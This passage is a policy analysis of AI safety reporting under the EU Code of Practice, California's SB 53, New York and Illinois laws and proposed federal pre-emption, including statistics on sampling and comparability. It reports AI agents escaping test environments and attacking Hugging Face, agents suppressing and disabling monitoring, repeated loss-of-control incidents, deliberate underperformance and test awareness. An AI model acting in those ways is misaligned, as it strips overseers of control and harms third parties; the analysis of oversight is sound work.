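Measure 7.3 also requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, a sample may be the full record of its actions on a task. The samples let the AI Office see what the model did, and might reveal problems that a summary score can hide, such as the model refusing to answer or the grader marking a correct answer wrong.

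Five samples are too few to catch anything but common faults. If a share *p* of the results is faulty, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows the fault is

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵

Five random samples have about a 97% chance of revealing a fault that affects half of the results, but only a 41% chance of revealing one that affects 10%. The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault. The Code allows the AI Office to ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, and the Office should probably do so routinely for the tests that a release decision depends on.

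The AI Office also has to trust that the samples are random. A developer could draw twenty sets and send the most reassuring one. The AI Office could easily prevent this by choosing the item numbers itself after the developer has finished the test.

### Standards for the evaluations

Appendix 3 of the Code sets standards for the tests behind the report. The tests must have *internal validity*, meaning the results are accurate for the test setting, with large enough samples and no test questions in the training data. They also need *external validity*, meaning the results are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Finally, they must be *reproducible*, meaning others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A developer can demonstrate reproducibility by having an outside party reproduce the results, or by giving the AI Office enough of the data, code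 and elicitation methods.

Elicitation must match both what the relevant attackers could achieve and the tools the model will have in normal use. The developer must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. It must also test its safeguards against attempts to get round them, such as jailbreaks or fine-tuning.

Evaluators need expertise in both AI evaluation and the risk being tested, along with enough staff, computing power, time and model access, including to a helpful-only version if one exists. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which would be hard to defend if OpenAI relied on Apollo's work for a major part of its risk assessment. This does not prove a breach, because the 20 days are an example and OpenAI also used other evaluators.

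Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators must also test the model. They must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. They must have relevant expertise and good information security, and agree to protect confidential information. The developer must give them adequate resources and must not store or analyse their test inputs and the model's outputs without their permission. This helps prevent leaks when evaluators run secret test items on the developer's servers, but it relies on the developer's promise rather than technical safeguards. Measure 3.5 separately gives external evaluators access after release.

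A developer does not need external evaluators if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer". It can also go without them if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in the Model Report why the exemption applies.

The second exemption is reasonable in a field with few specialists, but a developer could abuse it by offering poor terms or defining "qualified" too narrowly. The AI Office is trying to settle that definition. At a July 2026 workshop, it presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Experts from 19 organisations took part and asked for clearer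 criteria on financial and management independence. If the AI Office published the scores, a developer would find it much harder to claim that no qualified evaluator existed. The office has also planned a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists topics including what such evaluators may publish and how a report should mark redactions.

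### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A developer claims this status by comparing a new model with a *safe reference model*, separately for each risk. The reference model must either have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well, which in practice usually means having built it, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

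The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no other difference between the models that could materially increase the risk.

When the status applies to a risk, the developer does not have to get an external evaluation of that risk before release or give outside evaluators access for it afterwards. If the status applies to every identified risk, the developer also does not have to provide the six-month updates. It does not have to publish a summary of its Model Report, but it still has to send the AI Office the report and justify the status in it.

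This makes sense for a smaller and cheaper version of a model that the developer has already assessed in full. The second condition also produces a comparison of two models on the same benchmarks, which is rare in safety reporting. But the Code allows developers to disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially raise the risk, and these increases can add up. If five successive models each score two points higher than the one before, and each serves as the reference for the next, the fifth scores ten points above the original reference model. The AI Office can limit this drift by insisting on a comparison with that original model.

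Measurement error is another weakness. The Virology Capabilities Test had 322 questions when first published. At scores near 55%, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, if their errors are independent. A model that is really 5 points better than the reference model would still score no higher than it about 10% of the time. Samwald and colleagues require developers to allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for such errors, but they do not specify how wide it should be.

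### The regulator's copy and the public's copy

Most of the information the Code requires signatories to report goes only to the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish a summary of the Model Report "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The published summary can differ considerably from the Model Report.

| | Report to the AI Office | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
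| When the developer must provide it | By the time the model goes on the market, with up to 15 business days' grace | Only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks; never for a "similarly safe or safer" model |
| Evaluation results | All relevant results, with methods, elicitation and baselines | A high-level description of the risk assessment's results |
| Samples of what the model did | At least five per relevant evaluation | None |
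| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | A high-level description |
| What the developer may leave out | Only what national security law requires | Anything that would weaken the safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

Measure 10.2 leaves much to the developer's judgement. A company could argue that publication is unnecessary because the AI Office already has the full report and can assess the risk itself. The argument for publication seems stronger to the extent that outside researchers find problems that the developer and regulator miss, because publication then helps to assess the risk. The Code does not specify which reading is correct, so a developer that wants to publish little can choose the first.

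The Code also sets no title or format for the summary, so a developer can probably use its ordinary system card. The September 2026 cards for Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both describe the main test results and the safeguards, the two things a summary must contain. Both go well beyond a high-level description by giving scores for individual tests and the results of outside testing. But the Code does not require a summary to list its omissions, so a reader of one of these cards cannot tell what else the company told the AI Office, or whether the missing material would have changed the reader's conclusions.

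### What the AI Office could compare

Because the AI Office receives the test conditions along with the scores, it can sometimes see that a public comparison is misleading. Suppose two developers test how often attackers can get their model to help with a cyberattack. Developer A allows 100 attempts at each harmful request and reports that attackers succeeded on 12% of the requests. Developer B allows only 10 attempts at each and reports 4%. If the public summaries give only the percentages, B's model looks safer, but the AI Office can see from the full reports that B gave attackers fewer attempts.

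If every attempt on B's model has the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.04

and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%

On this assumption, B's safeguards are much weaker than A's. The real figure could be far lower than 34%, because some requests may never succeed however often an attacker tries. The AI Office can find out by asking B for a run with 100 attempts or by running its own tests, but a member of the public would not know there was anything to check.

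Even if A and B made the same number of attempts, they would still be using different harmful requests. The Code does not prescribe a common test, a number of attempts, or a score at which a model counts as dangerous. It encourages developers to share evaluation methods but does not require it. The AI Office can therefore explain many differences between two reports and still be unable to rank the models.

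The Code (Samwald et al.) does not prescribe particular tests, which is sensible because developers already retire tests within a year or two as models outgrow them. It instead requires "state-of-the-art" evaluations, defined as going beyond current best practice. This keeps the tests demanding, but it also pushes developers to replace them, and each replacement ends a series of comparable scores. The Code does not require developers to run the previous model on the new test, or to keep its weights so that someone else could, since the ten-year rule covers only documentation.

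The AI Office could fill this gap without changing the Code. It has the power to evaluate models, so it could run one secret test suite on every developer's current and previous models under the same conditions. That would be a lot of work for its evaluation unit, which had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The same people may also have to read long reports from several developers, check the samples and follow up on incidents. In the near term, the office will probably check selected claims rather than whole reports.

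### Objections from developers and critics

When the Code appeared, Andrews noted that companies had long complained that the EU's digital rules were too burdensome. Meta declined to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Google signed, but Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe. Developers do not all object to the same parts of the Code. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called the copyright chapter overreach.

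On the charge that the Code exceeds the Act, the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code creates no binding obligations and describes itself as guidance on existing ones. This is formally correct, since a provider can refuse to sign, but a regulator that has accepted the Code as adequate is likely to judge other methods of compliance against it. Providers that do not sign could therefore be held to details that Article 55 does not mention, such as five random samples or 20 business days of testing.

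To limit the burden, the Code lets developers refer to earlier reports instead of repeating them, cover several related models in one report, and reuse risk assessments that still apply. Small companies can give less detail. Writing up the results should add little work for a large developer that already publishes a 200-page system card. External evaluation and reassessment before each major change to a model are more demanding because they can delay a release.

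The Code addresses trade secrets by separating the full report from the public one. The AI Office has to keep the full report confidential under Article 78 of the Act, and the developer can remove commercial information from the public version. This protects companies from competitors as long as the AI Office can keep the reports secure. An unredacted report may describe a model's weaknesses and the defences around its weights, so a breach at the AI Office could help attackers target several developers at once. The Code lets the AI Office specify a secure channel for delivery, but the office also has to protect the reports after it receives them.

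Other critics think the EU demands too little or acts too slowly. Brando Benifei, who was a rapporteur for the Act in the European Parliament, urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively in response to the Hugging Face hack, 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts question how far those powers extend, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had also entered three companies' systems during a test.

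Keeping reports confidential addresses the developers' objection but also weakens public oversight. If the AI Office finds that a report overstated a model's safety, the Code does not require the Office to tell anyone. California's SB 53 relies more heavily on publication. The AI Office could allow some public oversight without revealing any company's secrets by publishing aggregate findings, such as how many reports included a human baseline or an external evaluation.

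## What California's SB 53 and similar state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and convened a group of experts to suggest an alternative. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as an attempt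 to carry out the experts' recommendations.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published by a group of experts in June, backed no particular bill but based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to implement SB 53, explains that under this approach the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, because they have most of the technical expertise. Government bodies then check the companies' claims.

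SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A draft from the summer of 2025 would have required large developers to have a yearly outside audit from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote in September. The July draft, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) examined alongside bills from other states, would also have made companies' assessments of risk from internal use public. Under the final law, summaries of these assessments go to a state office in confidence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

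### Who has to report, and what

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

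6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of SB 53's training-compute threshold. Under SB 53, a *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of a company's resources, so a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells little has only the lighter duties.

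| Duty | Who has it | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release, with basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public |
| Add summaries of the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement, and other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | The public |
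| Summarise any assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Large developers | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases an appropriate authority such as the police |

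A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information. SB 53 is not the reason for most of the detail in the long cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. The law is more likely to affect developers that would otherwise publish a few paragraphs or nothing.

The summaries need only cover *catastrophic risk*, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A cyberattack that a human hacker directs with a model's help appears to fall outside this definition, although developers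 regularly test for that kind of misuse. The definition also leaves out harmful manipulation, one of the four risks in the EU's Code.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Good-faith statements are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances.

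Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law without facing a fine under it. The fines are also small for the biggest companies. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, whereas the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit could do more damage than the fine.

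### Two compliant reports that nobody can compare

In its findings, the legislature described developers' reporting as inconsistent and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 made reporting mandatory but did little to standardise it. The law prescribes no test, metric, elicitation method or format. Each developer chooses the thresholds in its framework and reports its results against them.

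Suppose two developers give their models the same biology test under the same conditions, and both models score 61%. Developer A's framework sets the threshold for high risk at 70%, and developer B's sets it at 50%. In their summaries, A reports that its model "did not reach our high-risk threshold", and B reports that its model did and that the company added safeguards. Neither has to publish the score. Both summaries are true and could satisfy the law, but a reader would probably conclude that B's model was more dangerous. If A added no safeguards, B's product might be the safer one.

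Disclosures about outside testing are also hard to compare. A developer must state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, but the law does not define "extent" or require any involvement. A developer could write "An outside group tested the model before release" whether the group spent three days sending it questions or two months working with a helpful-only version, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests.

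Comparisons over time depend on whether the developer has kept the same thresholds. A company can raise a threshold at any time if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Readers therefore learn of the change, which they might not have before 2026. But the law does not require the company to keep the old version online or to say how earlier models would have fared under the new threshold.

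One clause of SB 53 could make reporting more uniform. It requires a developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. Developers don't have to adopt a reporting standard, but they could be fined for not following one they commit to in their frameworks. For instance, a developer whose framework says it will report biological tests according to STREAM could be fined if it doesn't.

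### What anyone outside can check

A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as its reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the redacted information for five years so that an investigator could later ask for it.

These rules serve readers better than the EU's Code, under which public summaries need not list their omissions. But they do not cover everything a developer leaves out. Developers choose what to include in a summary, and a test that was never in it has not been redacted. The five-year rule does not cover that test's logs either, unless they were part of a document the developer published with redactions.

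SB 53 protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for telling the Attorney General about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

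This could expose selective reporting that no reader of the report would notice. If a developer published only its most reassuring test runs, someone on the safety team would probably know, but might not come forward. Engineers whose jobs do not involve these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 gives the state little power to check a developer's results for itself. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but the law does not authorize it to test models or demand a developer's evaluation logs. The Attorney General can investigate violations but will usually need a reason to suspect one first.

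### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. The model was the first that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. For such models, the framework required protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

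OpenAI denied any violation. It said the extra protections applied only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the model's system card. It also said its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

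Outsiders can check only one of the two claims in dispute. Anyone can read the framework and judge whether OpenAI's interpretation is reasonable. But OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on what Nolan calls proxy evaluations to judge whether the model had it. The Midas Project argued that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a reason to doubt OpenAI's conclusion but does not refute it, since such benchmarks may measure something other than the long-range autonomy the framework refers to.

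The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome appears to be public. A ruling would have helped other developers. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework, and it is unclear how a court would treat a company that sincerely misread its own promise.

The case also shows that developers have an incentive to write vaguely, because vague commitments leave them more room to argue and are harder for the Attorney General to enforce. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described SB 53 as requiring little more than that a company adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. If vague plans turn out to be safer legally, the law could make frameworks less informative over time. California could discourage this by publishing guidance on how specific a framework has to be. Singer, Ziosi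 and colleagues list the level of detail among the main choices the state has yet to make.

### Why the incident rules missed the Hugging Face attack

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days that July, and OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state nevertheless said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law's four definitions of a critical safety incident explain why.

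| Critical safety incident | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, causing death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, on what is publicly known |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
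| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Arguable |

Only the fourth definition does not require actual harm. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception of the company, so the exclusion for tests may not apply. But the agents' escape was not clearly deceptive, because a program can defeat a control by finding an unguarded route to the internet without misleading anyone. Deciding whether the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe would also take some judgement.

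A later disclosure seems closer to this definition. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Depending on how they did it, that could count as deceiving the developer to subvert its monitoring. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

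The law did not require a transparency report on the experimental models either. As under the EU's Code, developers must report only when they release a model. Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it.

SB 53 was still relevant to the attack. A developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that models circumvent oversight. If OpenAI broke a commitment of this kind, the state could seek a penalty whether or not the attack was a reportable incident. The law's weak point was the reporting duty, which mostly applies only after people have been hurt. Reports are most useful when an attack reveals a serious danger without causing much damage, because the developer and the state still have time to act.

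From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports with anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. Because the definitions are so narrow, the first total could be close to zero even after a year of well-publicised hacks. A low figure would not be evidence that models stayed under control. The state's Department of Technology must also recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers, but that review does not cover the definition of an incident.

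### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September, and sued on 16 November. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that companies were starting to adopt the White House's voluntary safety framework around the time of the subpoena.

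The first page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, so the state does not have to show that an incident met SB 53's definitions, though it could still use a breach of SB 53 as an example of an unlawful practice. The penalties are $2,500 per violation for each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026), so it would take 400 violations to reach SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. But the state is also asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's conduct and to take away profits from the alleged violations, and SB 53's penalty clause provides for neither.

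According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most a third of them. But the figures may not be comparable, because "loss of control" could cover anything from a brief unauthorised connection to an attack on another company.

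The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes the general picture. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and was engaging constructively with the state, and that every major laboratory faced the same problem. No court has decided who is right, but the dispute suggests that a state without a right to inspect evaluations and incident logs may need months of litigation to establish basic facts.

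No suit or fine under SB 53's penalty clause appears to have become public by early December 2026. The law has been in effect for less than a year, so this is weak evidence of how well developers have complied. The state may have resolved some problems privately, found none, or lacked the information to investigate.

### A common standard for reports on internal use

SB 53's rules on internal use are the part of the law most relevant to the year's incidents, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. These rules are also the law's least specific. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not describe what an assessment should contain. The office might therefore receive summaries from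 different companies at different times, varying in length and covering different risks.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, published in May 2026 by the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a common standard for such reports. A shared format is easier to achieve here than for public model reports, because few companies file the summaries and a single office reads them. To make the summaries comparable, the format would have to specify at least the period covered, which models count as being in use, and what a company must say about each one. The most useful entries would probably be whether agents had access to the internet or to the code that monitors them, what share of their actions a person or an automated monitor reviewed, and how often the agents went beyond their instructions.

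Suppose one company reports 12 unauthorised actions by its agents in a quarter and another reports 40. If the first monitored 10% of its agents' sessions and the second monitored all of them, the first may have had about 120, assuming the monitored sessions were typical. Without the monitoring rates, the second company appears more dangerous because it monitored more. If a common format required only the number of incidents, companies would look safer by monitoring less.

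Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to give similar information to the federal government. Its proposed framework, ARI (2026), would require quarterly confidential disclosures about the automation of AI research, with "auditable metrics" and an account of human oversight, and disclosure of material changes within four business days. Quarterly reporting would match SB 53's default schedule, but the required metrics would make the reports much easier to compare and check.

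A reporting standard helps the public only if someone publishes the results. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the summaries to staff who need to see them, and the summaries are also exempt from the public records law. These limits have good reasons, since a description of gaps in a company's monitoring would help anyone trying to exploit them, possibly including the company's own models. The office's yearly report only has to cover incidents. If developers used a common format, the state could also publish totals or ranges describing developers' internal use of their models without identifying any company.

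### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The Carnegie Endowment wrote the following month that this version would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended act dropped the ban. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the convergence more important than the remaining differences, which they call "minor but meaningful".

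New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same two thresholds as SB 53, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she announced three differences from SB 53. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of 15 days, fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish yearly reports.

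The new office could matter more than the higher fines. SB 53 divides responsibility among an emergency agency, the Attorney General and a technology department, none of which specialises in AI developers. A dedicated office could learn how companies' frameworks differ and notice when a summary omits something that earlier ones contained. Whether it does will depend on its staff and budget. The shorter deadline will bring in reports sooner, but it won't increase their number unless the definition of an incident is wide enough.

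Illinois passed S.B. 315 in the spring of 2026, a few weeks before members of Congress released a federal draft, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together because all three combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise regard the New York and Illinois laws as similar frameworks inspired by SB 53. The Center for Strategic and International Studies adds bills in Michigan and Massachusetts to the list in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It sees an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, though the bills differ on definitions and scope.

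Developers may not produce a separate set of reports for each of the three laws. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many of them to follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of adjusting to each state. If they do, a single state that required outside audits or a fixed reporting format could change the reports published nationwide. For now, the laws' similarity mostly spares developers duplicate work. Reports do not become more comparable when a second state also lets companies choose their own metrics.

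### Whether a narrow law is enough

AEI calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Developers replace their tests so quickly that a 2025 statute naming a particular benchmark and pass mark would probably have been obsolete before the first transparency reports came out. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early could entrench bad policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence to base later rules on.

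Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also argues that SB 53 makes competition fairer. Much of the law legally requires what major companies already say they do, so a careful developer no longer loses out to one that skips the work.

These arguments support a law that avoids prescribing tests. They are weaker arguments against verification, because a state can check whether a developer ran the tests it described without telling it which tests to run. The expert report that led to SB 53 used the phrase "trust but verify", and the audit that legislators removed would have provided much of the verification. ARI writes that without outside assurance, the minimum standard of safety rests on "developer-made promises".

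Legislators may learn less than they expect from several years of filings if developers choose their own reporting thresholds and incident reports cover only the worst outcomes. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California should do more after SB 53. They want the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. Wiener went further, telling Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake. It is hard to know whether SB 1047 would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but its yearly audits might have examined OpenAI's test environments before the agents escaped from them.

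The year's events are clearer evidence against the reporting thresholds than against the general approach. California could lower the threshold for reporting incidents and require developers to report scores alongside conclusions and keep their evaluation logs, without prescribing which tests they run. A bill introduced in the state in December 2026 again addresses outside audits.

### Federal pre-emption

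Congress can override state laws, and SB 53 states that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of AI, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed a pre-emption statute by early December 2026.

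The most detailed proposal is a draft of the Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to ArcaMax, the draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. It is debatable how much of SB 53 this would suspend. The duty to assess risks from internal use looks like regulation of development, but the duty to publish a report at release might not. California's suit against OpenAI would be more likely to survive because it relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are not specific to AI.

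Pre-emption would not necessarily reduce reporting. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the federal draft would impose transparency and incident-reporting duties much like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It would also set up regular outside audits under CAISI and give the centre $100 million a year. The draft is therefore stronger on verifiability than the California law it might displace. The risk for states is that Congress could keep the pre-emption but weaken the audits during negotiations, as California's legislators weakened the audits in their own bill.

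The November 2026 elections changed the bill's prospects, but they remain uncertain. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think a federal standard is possible but the patchwork of state laws will continue. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Developers will therefore probably have to file under the state laws in 2027, when New York's takes effect and California publishes its first totals.

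## Access for vetted researchers to model versions and checkpoints

SB 53 requires developers to publish documents about their models, but it gives outside researchers no right to test them. Anyone can try a released model through its public interface, but many figures in model reports come from versions the public cannot use. Checking those figures requires the developer's cooperation. Some proposals would open these versions to *vetted researchers*, outsiders whose identity, purpose and security have been checked. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have already committed to one form of this access.

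### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort access by depth. With *black-box* access, a researcher can send the model inputs and read its outputs. *Grey-box* access adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal calculations. *White-box* access opens the internals completely. The claims a researcher can check depend on the access:

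| Access | What the researcher can do | Reported claim it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Send requests to the released product | How often the product refuses harmful requests or gives in to known jailbreaks |
| Interface with filters switched off | Send the same requests to the model alone | How much of the safety comes from the filters and how much from the model's training |
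| Visible reasoning text | Read what the model writes before it answers | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Whether the model lacks a dangerous ability even after strong elicitation, and whether its safeguards survive tampering |
| Weights and internal activity | Run the model independently, or inspect and alter its calculations | Whether the tested model is the one named in the report, and whether it has abilities that ordinary tests miss |

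Public access is weak even for the claims it covers, because request limits can leave a researcher with too few answers for a reliable estimate. If a model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a researcher needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Grey-box access can include log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to choose each next word. For a short answer, such as option B in a multiple-choice test, a researcher can read the probability from a single run. This helps less with long answers, because the model can phrase the same dangerous advice in many ways.

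A model's reasoning text does not always show that the model has recognised it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that test awareness could make safety assessments unreliable, including those the AI Act requires. This risk is one of the main reasons to let evaluators examine a model's internal activity as well as the text it produces.

Letting researchers fine-tune a model matters most when customers can fine-tune it too. In early 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al.) found that Google had reported dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 only with its safeguards in place. At the time, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune the model on any data, which made the safeguards easy to remove. An outside researcher with access to only the standard version could have confirmed Google's results and still misjudged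 what customers could do with the model.

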